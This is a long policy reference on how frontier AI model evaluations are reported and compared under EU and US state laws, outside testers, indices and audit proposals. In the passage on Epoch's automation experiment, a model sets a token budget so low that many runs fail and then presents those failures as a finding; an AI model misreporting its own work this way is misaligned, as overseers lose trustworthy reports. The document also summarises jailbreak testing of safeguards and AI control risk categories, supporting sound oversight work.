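The form would help readers identify which model a document describes. It has fields for a unique identifier, a list of public versions and, where available, evidence of authenticity. For a downloadable model, this evidence could be a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. The hash changes if anyone alters the file. For an online service, the evidence could be only the web address, which is weaker because a company can change the model without changing the address.

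However, the form has no section for test results. The AI Office must request the information and can request only the items it needs for a particular task, so it won't automatically build up a database of completed forms. The Code encourages companies to publish the information but doesn't require them to.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires test results in the Safety and Security Model Report, which only providers of models with systemic risk have to write. The provider must report all the results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, how it scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines.

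The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a description of the elicitation, and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. These requirements would fill several gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the public reports from spring 2025.

The public won't necessarily see any of this. Companies normally give the AI Office an unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market, but they have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected to such limited disclosure in a draft of the Code, arguing that companies building on a model would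 have no insight into its provider's decisions about risk.

The AI Office is therefore much better placed than the public to compare companies, but even its staff will find this difficult. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Companies can also choose how to express their estimates. Of the two invented companies from earlier, Alder could report a "moderate" risk and Birch a 2–5% chance of €100 million in damage. Both formats are acceptable, and the AI Office would have to ask more questions to find out which risk is larger.

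The Code does little to help readers compare models over time. It requires the report to describe how a model differs from the company's other models and to compare scores across "model versions". A version here means a variant of the same model, such as one with different tools or safeguards, so a company doesn't have to rerun its tests on the previous generation.

The one exception is that a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The company then doesn't need outside testing or a public summary. The public may therefore never see the Code's strictest comparison between releases, which applies to the models that a company considers least worrying.

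### Three states, one template

The three state laws have nearly the same structure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to adopt the same core template. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

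California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must include seven items, none of which would help a reader decide which of two models is more dangerous: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

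Under SB 53, large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps they took under their safety framework. They can put these summaries in a system card. The law doesn't specify how long the summaries should be, which tests they should cover or what details to include. Suppose one developer, Alder, writes that it assessed biological risk under its framework, that the model stayed below the framework's threshold and that no outsiders took part, while another, Birch, publishes 60 pages of scores and settings. Both could plausibly satisfy the requirement, provided that neither makes a materially false or misleading statement.

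The bill falls far short of what the legislators said was needed. They found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required. A California State Assembly (2025) analysis more accurately called the bill a "very light-touch approach".

SB 53 does fix some definitions. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as an autonomous cyberattack or expert-level help with certain weapons. This is more precise than most companies' own descriptions of severe harm. But developers still choose the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, so two companies can apply the same legal definition and reach different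 conclusions about equally capable models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same seven items and the same list of summaries. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement in a form that a state office prescribes. The statement covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its models' test results.

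New York may still have the easiest route to a common format. The RAISE Act gives the new office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If that power covers the contents of transparency reports, the office could issue a template without another vote in the legislature.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes slightly further, requiring large developers to provide their risk summaries in a "machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". But the Act's definitions don't include the term, and it sets no common field names. Alder could publish a file with the entry "bio_threshold: not reached" and Birch one with "CBRN_level: 2". Software could read both files, but it couldn't compare the entries until a person had worked out how they relate.

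Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York had considered one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits it. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

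### Where regulators did fix the fields

The Commission has shown that it can write a detailed template. On 4 November 2025 it published one for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Its fields follow the Code's list of required information, which includes the incident's dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A regulator can use these reports to count incidents by type and see how quickly each company responded.

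The public summary of training data has its own template too. Mondaq's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template* (2025) describes the version that the Commission presented in January 2025, and the final version followed in July. Other documents in this section also have set fields about what went into a model, but the summary is the only one that every provider in the EU must publish, whether or not it signed the Code. It should eventually let readers compare companies' data sources, which few companies used to describe in any detail.

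Incident reports are much less public. The three states also have fixed fields for them: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. But the reports are exempt from the states' public records laws. The public will get only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, and so won't be able to follow any one company's record.

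A company may also have to report an incident under the EU Code but not under the state laws. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the EU Code treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the company five days to report it. The state laws count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury or meets another part of the definition.

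The Hiroshima questionnaire is an intermediate case. Organisations answer the same questions about subjects such as risk assessment, governance and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers. Readers can compare two companies' answers question by question, as they can with the reports for the Stanford-led transparency index. But the answers are free text about each organisation's general practices, so readers can learn that two companies both test for cyber risk without learning whose model is better at hacking.

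### What companies have changed

Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It is separate from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. OpenAI published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026.

Keeping the two kinds of document separate lets a company promise more in its own policy than the law requires. But one company can then have two sets of thresholds, so the laws have probably made verdicts harder to compare so far.

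These laws and codes should still make changes to the frameworks easier to follow. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The EU Code requires a version number and a change log for every update, at least in the copy for the AI Office. Anthropic was already logging its revisions publicly, so readers will gain most where companies used to replace the old text without explanation.

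The Code applies only to companies that sign it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with the AI Act, but Meta can demonstrate compliance in another way, and its documentation may be organised quite differently from Google's or OpenAI's.

### Should the law fix a format?

A company that reports its weakest results in full looks worse than a rival that leaves them out, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The argument for a legally required format is that it removes this disadvantage, because everyone has to fill in the same fields. Most of the useful fields would also take very little work to complete, because a company that has run a test already knows how many questions the test had, which model snapshot it used and how many attempts it allowed.

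Companies seem to accept some rules of this kind. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which includes the machine-readable summaries and the audits.

The main argument against a legal format is that testing methods are still immature. Samwald and colleagues write that finding the most effective methods for ensuring safety "remains an evolving challenge", and they want companies to keep improving on current practice. The European Commission's drafters had considered attaching performance indicators to the Code's commitments. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they sharpened the reporting commitments instead and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

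New York's timetable shows how quickly a prescribed test could become obsolete. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect 19 months after it first passed. In that time OpenAI has released ten numbered versions of its main model, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. If the legislators had required scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that was respected in 2025, the law would have taken effect 11 months after OpenAI abandoned the test as unreliable. Companies would also have had a strong incentive to train for whichever test the law named.

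This is a good argument against writing particular tests or pass marks into law, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to describe whatever tests they run in a standard format. Every test has a number of questions and a scoring rule, and every score belongs to a particular version of a model. Fields for these details would have been as useful in 2019 as they are now, and they don't stop anyone from inventing a better test.

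Even a form for describing tests would need updating. One written in 2023 would probably have had no field for reasoning effort, a setting that changed Claude Opus 5.5's score on one index by 23 points. So it would be better for legislators to require a form and let an agency write and revise it. The Commission published its incident template less than four months after the Code, while New York took nine months to get from first passing the RAISE Act to its final version.

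A fixed form could also make some documents worse. A cautious company may now publish more than it has to because it isn't sure what a regulator or a court would consider sufficient. If a two-page form clearly satisfied the law, the company's lawyers might recommend publishing nothing more. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring the form in addition to the free-form summaries.

Another option is for governments to accept each other's paperwork. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let a developer meet one of its duties partly by agreeing to follow the safety requirements under the EU Code. The three state laws already let developers meet their incident-reporting duties through equivalent federal rules, if the state designates any. Such arrangements save companies from writing the same report several times, but readers comparing Alder's report with Birch's could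 still find them as different as before.

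## Can outside testing make up for inconsistent company reports?

Companies wouldn't need to agree on a reporting format if one outside tester ran all their models on the same tests with the same settings. Outside testers already do this for the general abilities of publicly available models, and their results are usually a better basis for comparison than the scores in system cards. They have done much less of this for dangerous capabilities and safeguards, because those tests often need access that only the developer can give.

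### One tester, many models

Artificial Analysis applies its own question sets, prompts and graders to every model and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with a score of 65 across nine sets of tests. Readers can compare that score with Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 58 in October if both come from the same version of the index.

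People who cite outside tests don't always check that the scores are current. In September, Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that other comparisons were reporting that Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 on the leading independent index. Those scores came from an outdated version of the index, and the two models were tied at 53 on the current one.

Models tested with identical settings can also use different amounts of tokens, time and money. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, almost four times the median, and O'Shei reports averages of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. A company with thousands of routine documents to process might reasonably choose a lower-ranked model to save time and money.

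The research group Epoch AI also runs models itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the work by the standards they apply to colleagues. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but a person who had submitted any of the work would have had to revise it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these two newer models hadn't met the standard either.

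A uniform test makes the scores within one ranking comparable, but outside testers still choose which tasks to include, so two testers can disagree about which model is best. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they judged it weak at software engineering. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, where they expect the most advanced models to matter less.

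### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It links 41 benchmarks through the models they have in common, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Google DeepMind funded that paper and some of its staff worked on it, but Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

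Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a computer estimates all the values together from the published scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, ARC-AGI and a programming test called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

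Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. With these values, the formula predicts scores of about 99.8% and 99.3% on ARC-AGI, so that test can no longer separate the two models. On WeirdML, it predicts about 91% and 87%. Most of the evidence for the five-point gap therefore comes from harder benchmarks.

The index's units are arbitrary, because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch says that when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests.

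The values also change when Epoch refits the index, even for models with no new results. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by Lee, gave Astra 166. Comparing that figure with Fable 5.2's 174 would give Fable 5.2 a lead of eight points instead of five. By December, a commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) was quoting 173 for Fable 5.2.

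Lifland reports that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's own version of the index, which adapts Epoch's code and adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page summarising one of Anthropic's cards, scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable because few results connect the two sets of data. Subtracting Astra's 169 from 179.4 would double Fable's lead.

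Epoch reports a 90% credible interval with each ECI, a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. People who quote only "174" leave this out. Two models may still differ when their intervals overlap, because some of the uncertainty affects both scores in the same way. For example, if the estimated distance between the two anchor models were off by 10%, Fable 5.2's score, which is 24 points above GPT-5's, would be off by about 2.4 points. Astra's score would be off in the same direction, so the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra would change by only half a point.

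The index also combines results from different testers and set-ups. Epoch AI uses its own runs, independent leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, scores that developers reported. It acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, and includes its own runs and the leaderboards partly to reduce this bias. Aigazine reports that Epoch now uses each model's best result across settings, so two models' scores may come from different levels of reasoning effort.

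A single number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In Lee's analysis, Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. A specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. The general index also excludes tests with Elo ratings, and it doesn't cover refusals, honesty or resistance to attack, so readers need other testers for those.

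### Who tests safety under the same conditions?

The main outside tests differ in how many models they cover and how much the public can see:

| Tester | Models tested under similar conditions | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| METR, time horizons | Leading models from several companies | Results for each named model |
| UK AISI, May 2024 | Five publicly available models | Results, with colours in place of the models' names |
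| UK AISI and its US counterpart, late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each alongside earlier models | A report on each |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models and four American ones | A report naming all seven |
| HELM Safety, November 2024 | 24 models at launch | Scores for each named model |

Of these outside tests, METR's time horizon is the closest to a long-running trend. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours. This helps forecasters judge how much work a model could do unsupervised, but it doesn't measure whether the model would misbehave.

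CAISI, a government body, made one of the clearest public comparisons of safeguards. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloadable weights, so the test didn't include any filters in DeepSeek's own service. That suits someone worried about criminals downloading the model, but a customer of DeepSeek's service might get different results.

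Stanford CRFM's HELM Safety covers more models than the government reports do. It combines five existing benchmarks, including tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks and social bias. These benchmarks are useful for comparing ordinary refusals, but they can't show whether a model would help an expert make a novel weapon.

The UK institute's tests of five anonymous models in May 2024 covered hacking, chemistry, biology and safeguards. Readers could compare the models with each other but couldn't check the results against any company's card. Readers also can't tell from the institute's more recent results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published in its own card, whether a competitor's model is safer.

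### What can prevent a fair test?

Claude Fable 5 caused problems for outside testers even though it was on public sale, partly because Anthropic's filters refused some questions or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, testers handled this in several ways:

- **Artificial Analysis** included the older model's answers, which made up about 8% of tasks in its index. Fable 5 came first with 64.9.
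- **Vals AI** published one set of scores with the replacement answers and another that counted refusals as failures. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on the science questions of GPQA Diamond it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.
- **The testers behind Agents' Last Exam** separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. On those it scored 22.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%.
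- **ARC Prize** declined to run its verified tests, because Anthropic's policy of keeping prompts for 30 days would have exposed its private questions.

Vals AI's approach is probably the most useful, since readers can see what customers get and how often the filters activate. But testers would need a helpful-only model or the restricted Mythos version to measure what Fable 5 could do without filters. The safeguards can also change at any time, so even a careful result may soon be out of date.

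A uniform set-up can also favour one company's models. Imagine that Alder has trained its model to work in Alder's own scaffold. The model solves 60% of tasks there, but only 50% in the tester's simple scaffold. Birch's model solves 55% in Birch's scaffold and 54% in the tester's. The uniform test puts Birch ahead, although Alder's customers would get better results. Agents' Last Exam ran Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, which avoids this problem but makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Testers with enough money could run every model in both its own company's scaffold and a shared one.

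Lack of time can also limit outside testing, as it did when Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. Even testers with more time and access may not be able to publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to non-public information but kept the right to redact it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

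METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning or compare the evidence with similar evidence from OpenAI. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives readers a reason to be cautious about the conclusions.

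### Reporting the conditions of an outside test

An outside report can leave out important details just as a system card can. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard record of the conditions under which an assessment took place. It has six parts:

1. who the testers were, including their expertise and background;
2. what they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the result obsolete;
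3. how they ran the test and interpreted the scores;
4. what access, computing power, time and money they had;
5. how they were chosen and who paid them;
6. who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections.

The testers also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can add all this to an existing report instead of writing a separate document.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research or government institutes were slightly better documented, averaging 0.97 across all items compared with 0.80 for the developers' 13 reports. But none of the seven got any points for selection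 and payment, and only three got any for access and resources.

These scores measure how complete the reports were, not how good the tests were, and they are too old to describe current practice. They do show that readers need to know more about a test than that it was "independent". For example, if Apollo had three days with one model and three weeks with another, a reader would need to know that before comparing the results.

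### Would audits produce comparable results?

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed that outside auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims. The auditors would look at the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and protects them from theft. They would assess its practices against regulations, industry best practice and its own policies. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical problems but may also benefit if audits become common.

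The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; more reliance on what the company provides | Recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
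| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Shared levels would help readers compare audits. A clean result at AAL-1 is weaker evidence than a clean result at AAL-2, even if the auditors use the same words. Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to follow a standard structure and to state when their conclusions stop being valid. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

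Two companies could both pass at AAL-2 while using different thresholds for biological weapons. Their results would be much easier to compare if auditors also applied a common standard to both, which the proposal allows by letting auditors define their own measures.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a separate body to oversee auditors. These measures would take time to set up, but CAISI or METR could extend a shared test to more models now.

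### What only developers can provide

Outside testers can largely solve the problem of companies using different questions, scoring rules and settings. They can also apply one threshold to every model, so readers don't have to work out whether OpenAI's "High" matches Google's "critical". This would improve on the public record, where Reuel and colleagues found that most pairs of model and benchmark have results from only one party.

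Outside testers can't search private training data for leaked test questions, and they can't identify the exact snapshot behind a product name unless the developer labels it. They also need permission to test a helpful-only model or an unreleased one. Only the developer can explain why it decided a model was safe enough to release, even if outsiders supplied the test results.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers internal measurements of how much AI research its models perform, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these figures, with access comparable to its own risk staff's. The evaluators could check the figures, but Anthropic would still have to collect the data and give them access.

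Outsiders also can't normally measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Companies don't give them the model from that stage. OpenAI published its pretraining loss trend in November, and Anthropic published its own in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

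Even if both curves are published, they may not be comparable. Suppose Alder's software splits a passage into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 2.0 per token. Birch's software splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens, and its model has a loss of 2.5 per token. The total loss is 500 for both, so the models predict the passage equally well, even though Alder's loss per token is lower. To make the curves comparable, the companies would need to use the same text and unit.

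Developers also control whether outsiders can extend a trend back to older models. If METR designs a better test next year, it can get a result for GPT-5 only if OpenAI still offers the original snapshot or runs the test for METR.

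## What is the smallest set of shared conventions that would allow trend analysis?

Companies could keep their own tests and thresholds and still let readers follow trends if they all published the same eight things about their results. Most of the eight already appear in some proposed format, but no format contains all of them. The biggest gap is that none of the formats appears to require a company to rerun its previous model when it changes a test, and without that rerun readers can't compare the old and new scores.

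### The formats on offer

EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues, is a short form that a developer fills in for one model. It lists the languages and types of input tested, gives each score with its metric and prompting method, and has a space for outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues filled in the paper's three completed cards themselves, using public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but not the metric or prompting method behind any of them. For OLMo-2, they found only one safety score, averaged over six datasets, so they couldn't tell how the model did on any particular risk.

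*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a data format, meant for software as much as for people, that stores each test run in one file. The file records who reported the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. It can also link to the model's answer to each question. Unknown settings are marked as unknown instead of being given an assumed default.

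This helps with cases like LLaMA 65B, an older open model with two published scores on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the testers used different software. The project's public database keeps both scores and the information that explains the gap. By 4 May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models.

People outside the project have started to use the format. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that contributors can display their records on Hugging Face model pages. The developers of AI tools for Drupal, a website-building system, chose the format for Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*. IBM is part of the team behind it, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. None of this shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publishes such records with its system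 cards, and a converter can't recover what a company never disclosed. The temperature and the output limit are each present only 23% of the time, averaged over the 31 kinds of source in the database.

Evaluation Cards, a proposal by Reuel and colleagues, builds on this database and gives every score a path with five levels: the family of related tests, any composite index that includes the test, the benchmark itself, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. For example, the path for GPT-5's score on "MATH" is MATH family, Artificial Analysis, MATH-500, advanced maths, and accuracy.

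The Evaluation Cards website already applies this to thousands of models. It flags missing settings, thin documentation, conflicting scores and results that only one party has reported, but it doesn't grade anyone. It also has a plain-language mode for policymakers. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation specified in their format. They plan to integrate the tool with Hugging Face and are in contact with CAISI and UK AISI.

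NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has published two relevant drafts. The first, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, came out as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. (Reuel and colleagues cite it under a different title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.) NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March and presented the practices as voluntary.

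AI 800-2 advises testers on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), it recommends stating what a test is meant to measure, giving confidence intervals or standard errors, and not claiming more than the test supports. It also treats whether to give a model internet access as an especially important choice, because the model may look up the answers.

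An international network of government AI institutes has since drawn on the draft. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which contains the network's advice on automated tests, refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on testing agents. The network's document doesn't cover safeguard tests or the interpretation of results, which are among the hardest parts of a system card to compare.

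NIST's second draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models. The default template for models requires a version number for the document and enough information to identify the model, but only recommends a version number for the model itself. It also recommends test results, and it treats measures of uncertainty and a change log as optional. NIST plans to submit the final version to a private-sector committee as a proposal for an international standard.

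This draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, excluding any filters around it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 would therefore count as one model, although their different safeguards can give them different scores. Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled way to include some system components and leave out others.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is mostly about how to test and how much to reveal. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, proposes three tiers of disclosure, because details that help other researchers repeat a biology test might also help someone planning an attack. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the Forum's member companies, but their involvement doesn't show that the companies follow the advice in their cards. The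 six issue briefs from 2026 in the Forum's *Publications* list cover other subjects, such as securing agents, testing in several languages and reporting incidents.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is the least useful of these documents for comparing models, because it is about companies. It is a draft for testing that helps companies decide what to put in financial and sustainability reports about how they govern AI, what risks they face and what they measure. It deliberately adds no new reporting standard and warns that metrics for AI's impacts are at an early stage. Companies are supposed to disclose only what could influence their readers' decisions, and an investor would rarely need to know which model snapshot was given a virology test, a detail that someone following the trend would need.

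### A minimum set

The set below is this reference's own synthesis. Each item is included because its absence has already misled readers or prevented them from comparing results. STREAM is the reporting standard, discussed earlier, for chemical and biological tests.

| What to publish | What can go wrong without it | Formats that already include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The exact snapshot and the safeguards that were on | Fable 5 scored 93% or 56% on GPQA Diamond, depending on how the tester treated its filters | STREAM; AI 300-1 (NIST's templates) for the model version only |
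| 2. The test version and the questions used | OpenAI's o3 seems better at virology than GPT-6 Astra, because o3 took an easier version of the test | Evaluation Cards; Every Eval Ever |
| 3. Attempts, tools, scaffold, token limit and reasoning effort | DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43% or 60% on Humanity's Last Exam, depending on whether it had tools | Every Eval Ever and STREAM for most of these; EvalCards for prompts |
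| 4. The number of questions and the margin of error | Readers had to work out from the decimals that OpenAI's "gore" test probably has 65 prompts | Every Eval Ever; STREAM; AI 800-2 for the error; AI 300-1 as an option |
| 5. The rule that leads from results to a verdict | OpenAI doesn't state how many of its four laboratory tests would have had to come out differently to change its verdict of High | STREAM |
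| 6. The previous model's score on any test that has changed | Astra seems to make twice as many unauthorised transactions as GPT-5.6 Sol, when it makes fewer | None as a requirement |
| 7. A log of tests added, altered and dropped | "Violence" and "gore" look like two tests, but OpenAI only changed the name | Evaluation Cards in part |
| 8. All of this in a machine-readable table | One collection of 22 cards ran to 476,000 words | Every Eval Ever; Evaluation Cards; AI 300-1 as a recommendation |

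With the first four items, a reader can judge whether two scores are comparable and whether the gap between them is larger than chance would explain. With the fifth, a reader can judge whether two verdicts are comparable. The fifth should include how refusals are scored, since Astra passed OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge only because refusals counted as correct answers.

The last three items turn separate comparisons into a series. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a benchmark is still in use or has been replaced, which would partly cover the seventh item, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark. AI 300-1 has an optional change log, but it covers changes to the model after release, not changes to the tests.

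These conventions don't require companies to use the same tests or thresholds, so they would make each company's own trend readable but wouldn't show whether Google's critical level is stricter than OpenAI's High. The best addition would be item-level results. Even a list of right and wrong answers by question number, without the questions themselves, would let readers measure small differences more precisely. Item-level results aren't in the minimum set because a trend of more than a few points is usually visible without them.

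Rerunning only the previous model on each new version of a test is also a minimum, because errors accumulate across versions. Suppose a company changes a test at each of nine releases, and each link between the old and new versions has a standard error of 0.2 on the logit scale. If the errors are independent, the combined link from the first version to the last has a standard error of 0.2 × √9, or 0.6. An error of that size could make a model that really scores 50% appear to score 65%. Running one much older model on every new version as well would reduce this error.

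### One real result, filled in

In September 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 58% on VCT, the test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Its record would look like this:

| Item | What the card gives | What it doesn't state with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Two accounts: all tests in the section used the final snapshot, and several automated ones used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot | Which of them produced the 58% |
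| Safeguards | Reduced safety training, if it was the helpful-only snapshot | Whether it was |
| Test version and questions | Anthropic's updated implementation, with images | A version number; whether it used every question |
| Attempts, tools, scaffold, token limit, effort | The update supports newer reasoning settings | The settings themselves |
| Sample size and error | – | Both |
| Rule | A score above 22.1%, the average for expert virologists, is notable | What score would have changed the verdict on biological weapons |
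| Previous models on the changed test | Mythos 5: 59%; Opus 5: 55% | – |
| Change to the test | Anthropic updated it after testing Mythos 5 | A new name to separate the two versions |

Some of the missing details may be elsewhere in the card, but it has more than 200 pages, and a reader who found a general setting would still have to decide whether it applied to this test.

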